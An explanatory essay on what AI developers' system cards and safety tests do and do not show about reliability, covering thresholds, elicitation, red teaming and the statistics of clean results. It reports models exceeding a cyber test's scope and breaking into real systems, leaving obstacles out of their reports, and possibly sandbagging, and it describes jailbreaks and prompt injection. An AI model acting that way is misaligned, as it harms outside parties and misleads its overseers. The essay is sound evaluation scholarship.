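# Mistaking AI developers' safety tests for proof that a model is reliable

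## What developers test before releasing a model

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish many of the results. They check, among other things, whether a model could help someone make a weapon, how easily users can persuade it to break its rules, whether it deceives the people it works for, and how often it gets facts wrong. Courts, regulators and buyers sometimes treat these results as evidence about things the tests didn't measure.

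In a hypothetical case, a software vendor offers a hospital a tool that writes discharge summaries, which record the diagnosis, treatment, medicines and doses for the patient and the family doctor. The tool runs on a large language model from a major developer, and the vendor states in its brochure that the model "passed rigorous safety testing". The hospital worries that a summary will leave out a blood thinner or give the wrong dose of insulin. If the vendor's statement is true, what has the hospital learned about how often such errors will happen?

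How much a safety test shows about a model's reliability depends on what the developer tested, which version of the model it tested, and why. The system card is the place to look for these details.

### The system card

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that a developer writes and publishes with a new model, describing its tests of the model and its decision to release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and reports results in seven areas, from weapons risks to model welfare. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests. Outside evaluators ran others, and their findings informed the decision to launch.

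That decision mostly concerns severe risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for catastrophic harm. Testers check whether a new model crosses one of them, and the company then decides which safeguards the model needs and who may use it. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusal or filters, meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. In this case, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It gave the public a version with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and kept a more permissive version for people and organisations it had vetted.

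OpenAI works in a similar way under its Preparedness Framework. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cyberattack ability, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI still released it, with stronger protections. A worrying result can therefore change the terms of release without preventing it. Setting the thresholds also takes a good deal of judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, though he granted that its decisions are usually good.

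### Four kinds of test

Most of the tests in a system card fall into four kinds.

| Kind of test | A sample question |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Could the model help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon? |
| Safeguards and red teaming | If a user disguises a request for such help as a scene in a novel, does the model still refuse? |
| The model's own behaviour | When the model cannot finish a job, does it admit this or report the job as done? |
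| Accuracy and hallucination | When the model does not know a date, does it leave the question open or state a wrong one with confidence? |

For dangerous capabilities, testers want to see the most a model can do. Anthropic's biology testers gave the model long virology tasks and virology questions with images, and had experts plan imaginary attacks with its help and rate how useful it was. On the image questions, the model scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.221. For part of this work, the testers used an earlier version of the model without its trained refusals, because frequent refusals would hide much of what it knows. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it also affects test settings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company measures capabilities with the model reasoning at maximum effort, but runs its safety tests (on disallowed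 content and mental health, for example) at the lowest reasoning setting, which covers the vast majority of use.

Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model misbehave. Many of these inputs are jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker adjusted its approach over several turns based on the model's replies, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. Testers also try prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read during another task. Gray Swan, an outside firm, ran 1,810 such attacks on GPT-6 Astra and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for the previous model. The hospital has some reason to care about this because its tool will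 read letters and records from elsewhere.

Some tests examine how a model behaves when no attacker is pushing it, though testers often design the situations to tempt it. OpenAI gave its models a task that called for a web search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message failed to mention the problem. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, left it out ten times as often as Astra. Anthropic automates much of this work by having an earlier model put the new one through about 2,100 invented situations and grade what the new one does.

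One of Anthropic's grades, for "input hallucination", is close to what the hospital wants to know. Input hallucination includes misrepresenting the contents of files given to the model, so a discharge summary that omits a medicine in the record could well count. The new model did this significantly less than earlier ones. But the scores depend on which situations the testers chose to include, and Anthropic advises using them mainly to compare models. The newer model is therefore probably the better choice of the two, but the hospital can't use the scores to estimate how many summaries per hundred will be bad.

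Developers also test for accuracy and hallucination. A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes with confidence, and testers count hallucinations separately from correct answers because a model can also decline to answer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, reports that the August version of GPT-5 answered 46% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, correctly, hallucinated on 49%, and did neither on about 5%. When answering from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

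Developers do sometimes test for errors, however. For Astra, OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual mistakes by earlier models, and checked whether the new model made mistakes in the same places. It made substantially fewer. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to make mistakes in them, and it warns readers not to treat the error rates as those of ordinary use. The company also ran HealthBench Professional, a public test of how well models handle clinicians' requests. Astra scored 64.7 on a 100-point scale after an adjustment for the length of its answers. (OpenAI corrected its HealthBench figures nearly three weeks after publication because it had misconfigured the test.) The score reflects how well the answers met a set of grading criteria, so the hospital cannot use it to calculate how often discharge summaries would contain wrong doses.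 It is still probably the result in the card closest to the hospital's work. The hospital cannot tell from the words "safety testing" whether the vendor meant this result or the one about cyberattacks.

### Outputs and effects

In an explainer for policymakers, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides safety tests another way, into those that examine only a model's outputs and those that examine what happens in the world when people have access to the model. Grading a model's answers to virology questions tests its outputs. An uplift study tests effects by comparing how well one group of people does a task with the model and another group does it without.

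A model can score well on its answers but have little effect on a would-be attacker if it gives correct information that anyone could have found with a search engine. Tests of effects are also harder to run cleanly because the people in them differ. CSET cites a 2024 study by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the RAND Corporation, in which participants planned biological attacks. Their success had more to do with their expertise than with whether they could use a language model. CSET also counts red teaming as a test of effects, because it looks at how an attacker might get around a model's safeguards. Red-teaming results can also vary with the testers' expertise, and even with their mood that day.

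The hospital could use both kinds of test. To test outputs, a pharmacist could compare a few hundred of the tool's summaries with the patients' records and count the mistakes. The hospital could also introduce the tool on some wards and not others, then count medication errors among both groups of patients after they go home. The second test might give better results than the first because doctors catch the tool's mistakes before signing, or worse results than expected because doctors who trust the tool stop reading closely. CSET cautions that a good result on a test task does not guarantee a good result in real use, and this applies to both kinds of test.

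### Accuracy, reliability, safety and certification

Accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that are correct on a stated set of tasks, and the figure means little apart from those tasks. A model that answers 95% of general medical questions correctly may be more or less accurate at copying a list of medicines from a messy record, and the only way to find out is to test it on such records.

A reliable model performs correctly across repeated tries, varied wording and the conditions of actual use. The discharge tool might write 95 good summaries out of 100 in a demonstration. Despite that accuracy, the hospital cannot rely on it if the five bad summaries all belong to elderly patients on a dozen drugs, or if a second run on the same record produces a different dose.

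Safety is the most ambiguous of the four terms. In a system card, it mostly means that a model is unlikely to cause serious harm, either because somebody misuses it or because it acts in ways its developer did not intend. On a hospital ward, it means that patients are not harmed. A nurse who finds a tenfold error in an insulin dose suggested by a model will call it a safety failure, even though nobody misused the model and it was carrying out the task it was given. Developers do some testing relevant to patient safety, such as the health benchmarks, but the thresholds that govern release concern weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control.

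Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a defined thing meets a defined standard. Anthropic (2025) reports that its AI management system, the way the company organises and oversees its work on AI, was certified to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. This certificate covers the company's procedures and does not measure how often a Claude model gets a dose right. In a system card, the results are reported by the company that built the model and decided to sell it, rather than by an independent body.

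### The model and the product

A model is the trained AI itself. A vendor builds a product around it by adding instructions, data, software and human checks. The sentence in the brochure is about the model, not the whole product the hospital is buying.

The product a customer uses can behave differently from the model alone. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions that followed in November. When one of Fable 5.1's filters blocks a request, an older model can take over the conversation. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the filters and substitute models in place and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures than from the new model alone. In Anthropic's chat application, the instructions the company places before each conversation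 improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

Developers deliberately run some tests without the product's safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra for jailbreaks without its production filters, and for deception without the standing instructions that discourage deception in OpenAI's own applications, because it wanted to see what the model would do unaided. A reader who takes those results as a description of ChatGPT could easily think the product is worse than it is.

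With the discharge tool, the opposite mistake is more likely. The vendor has written its own instructions for the model, connected it to the hospital's records, and fitted its output to a template. A doctor may also have to sign each summary. The connection might drop the last day's blood results, so that the model accurately summarises an incomplete record. The doctor might catch a wrong dose that the model made up. Either would change the number of errors that reach patients. The developer could not have measured that change, because it tested the model before release and has probably never seen the vendor's software.

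People misread a developer's safety tests when they take them as proof that a model gives correct answers at a particular task. One mistake is to assume that a model that is unlikely to help with a weapon or deceive its user will also get the insulin right. The other is to treat a company's account of what it tried and what it found as a guarantee from somebody independent. The brochure makes both mistakes easy, because a hospital manager who reads "safety" will think of patients, and on reading "passed" will picture an examiner.

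## Dangerous-capability tests and what "below the threshold" means

A model passes a dangerous-capability test by scoring low. Developers usually report this by saying the model is "below the threshold". How much that means depends on the harm the testers had in mind, the task they used as a proxy for it, how hard they tried to get the model to succeed, and where the developer set the threshold.

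### A biology trial, step by step

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it checked whether the model could help a well-funded team develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. The company has two thresholds in this area. The lower one, CB-1, covers help with known weapons, and Mythos 5.1 had reached it in September. The higher one, CB-2, applies to a model that could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and in November it judged the same of Mythos 5.2.

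Anthropic can't ask a team to build a new weapon and see whether it works, so, like other developers, it uses proxy tasks, which are safe jobs that call for some of the same skills. People worked with Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria, not people) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. OpenAI used different proxies for GPT-6.2, its November model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. In another, it had to estimate whether 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics would support the hypothesis behind them. Developers who use a proxy are assuming that a model that struggles with the harmless job would also struggle with the harmful one.

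The score also depends on elicitation, and in a trial like Anthropic's, the participants do much of this work. In passages of the card that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says that the teams ran into significant operational problems, not necessarily because of the model's ability but because of particular products and tools. With better software, the same model might have scored higher.

Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, including the best one, from a team of bacteriophage experts. Anthropic also saw "subtle yet pervasive failures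 of judgment". For example, the model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overstated the importance of small variations on existing work.

The estimate of working days had nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, and because CB-2 is defined in words, not numbers, somebody had to decide which mattered more. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he wants Anthropic to say what kind of higher number would have changed the verdict. In June, Anthropic itself called the same judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it still held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

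Finally, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations, as before. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards allow it to offer the model to all users. If the hospital's vendor said this model was "below the threshold", the claim would be right about CB-2, but the hospital would not learn that the model was capable enough to need safeguards anyway.

### Lower and upper bounds

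A high score is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a low score is of what it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that when a model completes a task, testers know for certain that it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they know only that it failed with the methods they tried.

Luck aside, the score a model gets when testers use a particular elicitation method can't exceed the best score that any method could draw out of it. A score above the threshold therefore means the model's best score is above it too, but if the score is below the threshold, the best score could be on either side.

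The gap between the two can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model then exploited 71% on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. If the threshold had been 50%, the first team would have reported the model as far below it and the second as well above it, although nobody had retrained the model.

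A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2's scores fell slightly on the tests for the lower of OpenAI's two biological thresholds, but the scores alone cannot show whether sandbagging contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that it may have, though he says this is mostly because he worries about sandbagging in general.

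Still, a low score can be useful evidence. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, where the worry is misuse by people, testers don't have to find A, only to get more out of the model than attackers will. Testers can have advantages, such as a copy of the model that its developer has not trained to refuse. SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI, had such advantages when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. It reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI supplied a variant with no biological safeguards and suggested ways to bring out its full capabilities. However, SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, and an attacker can take months.

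The testers' failure to get dangerous help under those conditions is decent evidence about what an amateur could do, but much weaker evidence about what a government laboratory could do. Barnett and Thiergart add that anyone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) will be in much the same position as the testers. They are even more pessimistic about a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had brought out. In practice, "below the threshold" means that these testers, with these tools and this much time, did not get the model to show the dangerous capability.

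Developers try to leave room for error by looking for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this will always work, because the weaker and the dangerous abilities could appear together. Even when a warning threshold works as intended, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, had access to extensive private data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

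The dispute continued with the next model, Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that it had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds, and cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

### Passing through lack of ability

The thresholds in dangerous-capability tests mark levels of ability, so a model can stay below all of them because it isn't good at much. A pocket calculator would pass every such test in a system card, and so would a language model too weak to write a coherent paragraph.

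Large models can also pass dangerous-capability tests because they lack the ability being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, in AI research, Mythos 5 remained "well below the capability level of our human engineers". This is reassuring for anyone worried about AI systems that build better AI systems, but it would be unlikely to help a vendor sell the model.

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims or behaving in ways that their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the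 safeguards around the models or the training meant to align them.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. These terms gave them no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of limited ability, although reviewers with fuller access might have weighed the safeguards differently.

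Anthropic's own argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) depends partly on its models being unable to do certain things. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and the first limitation the report lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

Suppose the hospital's discharge tool runs on one of these models. METR's review suggests that the model probably lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe. The hospital shouldn't count this for or against the tool, because copying a list of medicines takes very different skills. A model that fails at sabotage might write excellent summaries or poor ones. This reassurance is also short-lived, since the next model will probably be more capable, and the developer will then need a different reason to call the risk low.

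### Able models that still make mistakes

A model can also cross a threshold and still be unreliable. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to outside users that reached "High" for AI self-improvement. But according to the card's findings, as listed by Mowshowitz, Astra and its companion model, Sol, were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This would matter in a hospital, where a doctor who signs a summary needs to know if the tool could not open the latest blood results.

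On the Virology Capabilities Test, Astra answered about 61% of the questions correctly in SecureBio's testing, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. It did nearly three times as well as the experts and still got about 39% wrong, leaving out the questions it refused. For an attacker, six right answers in ten may be plenty, since a person can check an answer and ask again, and testers accordingly often count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. A ward that had to work out which summaries to throw away would be better off without the tool. (The 39% is not an estimate of the tool's error rate, because the virology questions are much harder than most paperwork.)

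Astra's results varied even within biology. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it did about three percentage points better in virology and modestly better on human pathogens, but worse in molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. Since a new model can improve in one branch of biology and get worse in another, its rating for cyberattacks is a poor guide to how it will handle a patient's notes.

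Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, is a similar case. METR (2026) tested it before release and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results somebody can check. One was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which the aim is to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Judging a speedrun takes only a clock and a target score, whereas someone has to read the patient's record to discover that a discharge summary has left out a blood thinner. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic was able to review and edit METR's summary, and METR signed off on the final text.

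### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. The model is old and weak by the standards of late 2026, but the institutes were unusually direct about how people should read their results.

The American and British institutes tested biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the effectiveness of safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests. In biology, the American institute used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A reader who saw only the results without tools would have underestimated the model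 in the way Barnett and Thiergart describe. The British institute chose not to publish its biology findings.

The institutes said that their testing period was short and that users would probably find more ways to improve the model's performance and get around its safeguards. They calculated error bars by dividing the standard deviation of the scores across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. Those bars mainly reflect how the result might have changed with a different sample of tasks. They do not cover the chance that a better method would have raised every score, so a narrow error bar around a low score is not evidence that the model had reached its limit.

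The report opens by warning readers not to take the results as an indication of whether any system "is safe or appropriate for release". The institutes had examined a narrow set of domains at one point in time, and an updated version of the model might produce different findings. They had also compared the model with three others, but did not intend this as an endorsement of any system's "suitability for any particular task". The comparison was a poor guide to suitability because they had tuned their test software to get the most out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its predecessor, and had ignored differences in cost. That made sense for finding out whether the new model was more dangerous than the others, but a hospital choosing between them would have needed a fairer comparison.

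The four domains did not include the model's own conduct. By 2026 the British body, now called the AI Security Institute, was also reporting on conduct, after something went wrong in a test of cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes what the institute reported in August. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had tested on cyber tasks when it came out in June. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

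### Gaps in the developers' reasoning

Many system cards give a set of scores and then a verdict, with little explanation of how the scores support it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the verdict usually depends on two assumptions, that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests is unlikely to cause harm with it, and that testers will see warning signs before a dangerous ability appears. In an earlier paper, they argued that developers should state and justify such assumptions. Mowshowitz's complaint about CB-2 is a narrower version of this argument, because readers who don't know what score would have counted as failure can't tell how close the model came to it.

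Outsiders also find it hard to check the evidence. MCNAIR published an independent review of Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, and noted that the decision relied on human-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, when Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.8. Trials with people are closer to real use than multiple-choice questions are, but they are small and slow, and an outside group cannot easily repeat one to check the results.

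Developers have responded in part. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biological tests by the threshold they help to assess and lists others separately as informational, so readers can at least see which tests fed into which rating. Anthropic has gone further by publishing risk reports that set out an argument and inviting METR to criticise them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered an early report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of the report on Opus 4.6 and said it expected Anthropic to make the public version consistent with the later one.

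The August 2026 report breaks its case about misalignment into eight numbered claims, one of which is that Anthropic's list of ways things could go wrong is sufficient, and then lists limitations. This partly answers the complaint that developers don't explain themselves, since a critic can say which claim is weak. The answer is only partial because METR criticized this same argument in October.

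The report also covers only misalignment, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, so the hospital's question would remain unanswered even if METR had accepted every claim.

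## Red teaming and what a clean result shows

Once a developer decides a model is capable enough to need safeguards, red teamers try different ways to get past them and record what works so the developer can fix it. Sometimes they find nothing. In September, Anthropic wrote, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1."

A clean result, meaning that a test found no failure, is easy to overinterpret. Anthropic's sentence covers only the most serious kind of jailbreak and describes a search that had found none so far. A vendor could shorten it to "no jailbreaks", and a hospital manager could take that to mean "no failures".

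### How the search affects the result

Red teamers with more skill and time find more flaws. In December 2025 the British government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that models had become much harder to break. Red teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models, and several hours, roughly 40 times as long, in the next. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A team that stopped after an hour might have reported a clean result for the newer models.

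Outside testers often have little time. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days when it assessed the model's ability in AI research, and it got most of its evidence from Anthropic. That was a capability assessment, but red teamers with the same amount of time would also have to leave a lot untried. Their results also depend on what access they have, because a model with its production filters switched off is easier to break than the one customers use.

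A clean result also depends on what the red teamers were told to look for. A red teamer assigned to get help with a weapon will record a refusal as a success for the safeguards. If the same reply misstates the safe dose of a common medicine, the red teamer has not been asked to record that error.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched its own records. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts,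 had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The second search is much better evidence than the first, partly because it included records that Anthropic had not previously thought to check.

### What one failure proves

If red teamers can reproduce a forbidden output from a model, the model can fail in that way. A long run of clean trials doesn't disprove this, although the developer may fix the fault before release.

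Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies the strength of evidence from a reproduced failure. If a testing procedure would report a failure by mistake one time in 100, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of that failure by 100. A clean run hardly changes those odds, because a model that fails very rarely will usually produce a clean run too.

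A found failure is much weaker evidence of how often the model fails. Mythos 5 behaved badly in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%) in AISI's cybersecurity test, but Anthropic points out that the conditions were unusual. The 21% rate isn't the chance that the model will attack a stranger when someone asks it to tidy a spreadsheet. Even under the test conditions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in ten to one in three, because there were only 43 runs.

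Red teamers also look for the inputs most likely to make the model fail, so their success rate mostly reflects how well they chose those inputs.

### The rule of three

A clean result does limit how high a model's failure rate can plausibly be. Suppose the model fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another. The chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the limit, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

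After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. A model with a 1% failure rate would still pass 300 trials in a row about 5% of the time. Kaur credits this method to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to public tests of harmful requests. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a clean run gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. The largest test Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which gives a bound of 0.14%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials.

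The bound is the highest failure rate that the result hasn't made implausible. It isn't an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. Nor does it mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, since that chance would depend on what one had reason to believe before the test. For a service that handles a million such requests, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

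Kaur also uses a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. The ratio is the chance of getting the result if the model has the higher rate, divided by the chance of getting it if the model has the lower rate. A ratio near 1 means the result is about equally likely at either rate, so the testers learn very little from it. A ratio near 0 means the result strongly favours the lower rate.

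A developer who runs 520 prompts and gets no harmful outputs has little evidence that the model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. A model with the higher rate would produce no harmful outputs in such a test about 59% of the time, and a model with the lower rate would do so about 77% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher one at 44%, slightly below the original 50%. The two rates are close, but that is only part of the problem, because the ratio would be 0.59 even if the alternative were a model that never failed.

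The same 520 clean prompts are much better evidence when the harm is more common. Suppose the model's rate of harmful outputs is either 1% or 0.5%. At 1%, it should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and it would produce none only about one time in 200. The ratio of the chance of a clean result at the higher rate to the chance at the lower rate falls to 0.07. Someone who started with even odds should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 7%.

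Kaur then compares a clean result with a single failure. The table gives the likelihood ratio for each, calculated with Kaur's formulas. A ratio below 1 favours the lower harm rate, and one above 1 favours the higher.

| Harm rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

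For rare harms, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. Above a rate of about 0.13%, the clean result is stronger. At the rates in the top row, even a single failure in 520 counts in the model's favour, though less than a clean result does, because the worse model should have failed about five times. These comparisons concern how often the model fails, and a single failure still matters because it proves that the model can fail.

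Kaur uses the ratio to define an "evidential ceiling", the most that one result can change a person's belief given a fixed testing budget. A clean result is the most reassuring one a set of prompts can give, so the size of the set fixes the ceiling in advance, and relabelling or regrouping the results afterwards can't raise it. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above roughly 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any kind of weapons help is rarer than that, because nobody has good figures. If some kind is rarer, Kaur argues that developers should stop building larger prompt sets for it and look for another kind of evidence.

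How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and who begins with even odds. When the higher rate is 1%, this regulator would want 915 clean trials, which a developer could run in an afternoon, but when it is 0.01%, the regulator would want 92,097.

The mathematics is old, as Kaur says, and the harm rates in the examples are assumptions. The method is useful because a developer can use it to work out before a test how much a clean result would prove.

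### When the assumptions fail

These calculations depend on independent trials, on test inputs that represent real use, and on a fixed rule for scoring the outputs.

Trials often aren't independent because test writers reword a few templates many times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Kaur suggests a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three hundred clean prompts then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats the correction as approximate, but clustering always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

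Developers can also be unclear about what counts as a trial. Kaur looked at Anthropic's card for Claude 2, an early model. It reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled and scored five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card did not give the number that were more harmful than the refusal. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

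If the inputs don't represent real use, the bound applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. In principle, a model could pass every test prompt and still respond harmfully to nearly everything users type. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is to be expected, since both sets are lists of harmful requests. They may be a fair sample of what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

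The scoring rule decides which outputs count as failures. A grader who counts partial help will find more failures than one who counts only complete instructions, so "no failures" means something different in each case. If the testers change the rule halfway through, the total no longer describes a single rate. If the grader misses harmful answers, a clean result may only show that the grader is poor. For very rare harms, counting partial help can be useful because it raises the failure rate, which may then be high enough for a test of practical size to detect.

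In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part. A model that declines a job has no opportunity to sabotage it, so those runs provide little evidence of what it would do if it accepted.

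### Campaigns by skilled attackers

An expert red teamer's messages aren't independent trials, because the red teamer bases each one on the last reply. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 such messages has run one trial. A hundred refusals in a single campaign therefore can't go into the 3/n formula as n = 100. A second trial would need a different person to start over with no knowledge of the first attempt.

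One good campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of strong ones. If that team fails to break a new model, the likelihood ratio for weak versus strong is 0.11. Testers using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

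Suppose the team also breaks 85% of the strong models. The team looks just as formidable, but five failed campaigns in a row give the developer less evidence than one did before, because the team breaks weak and strong models at nearly the same rate.

To know which kind of team they have, testers need to measure how often it breaks a positive control, which is a model they already know to be vulnerable. They also need to know roughly how often the team breaks models that are acceptably safe, which Kaur thinks is harder to estimate. Kaur says laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never publish the results. Anthropic's sentence about Fable 5.1 would be much easier to evaluate if Anthropic also reported the number of separate campaigns and the same red teamers' record against models known to be weak.

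### Comparing attack success rates

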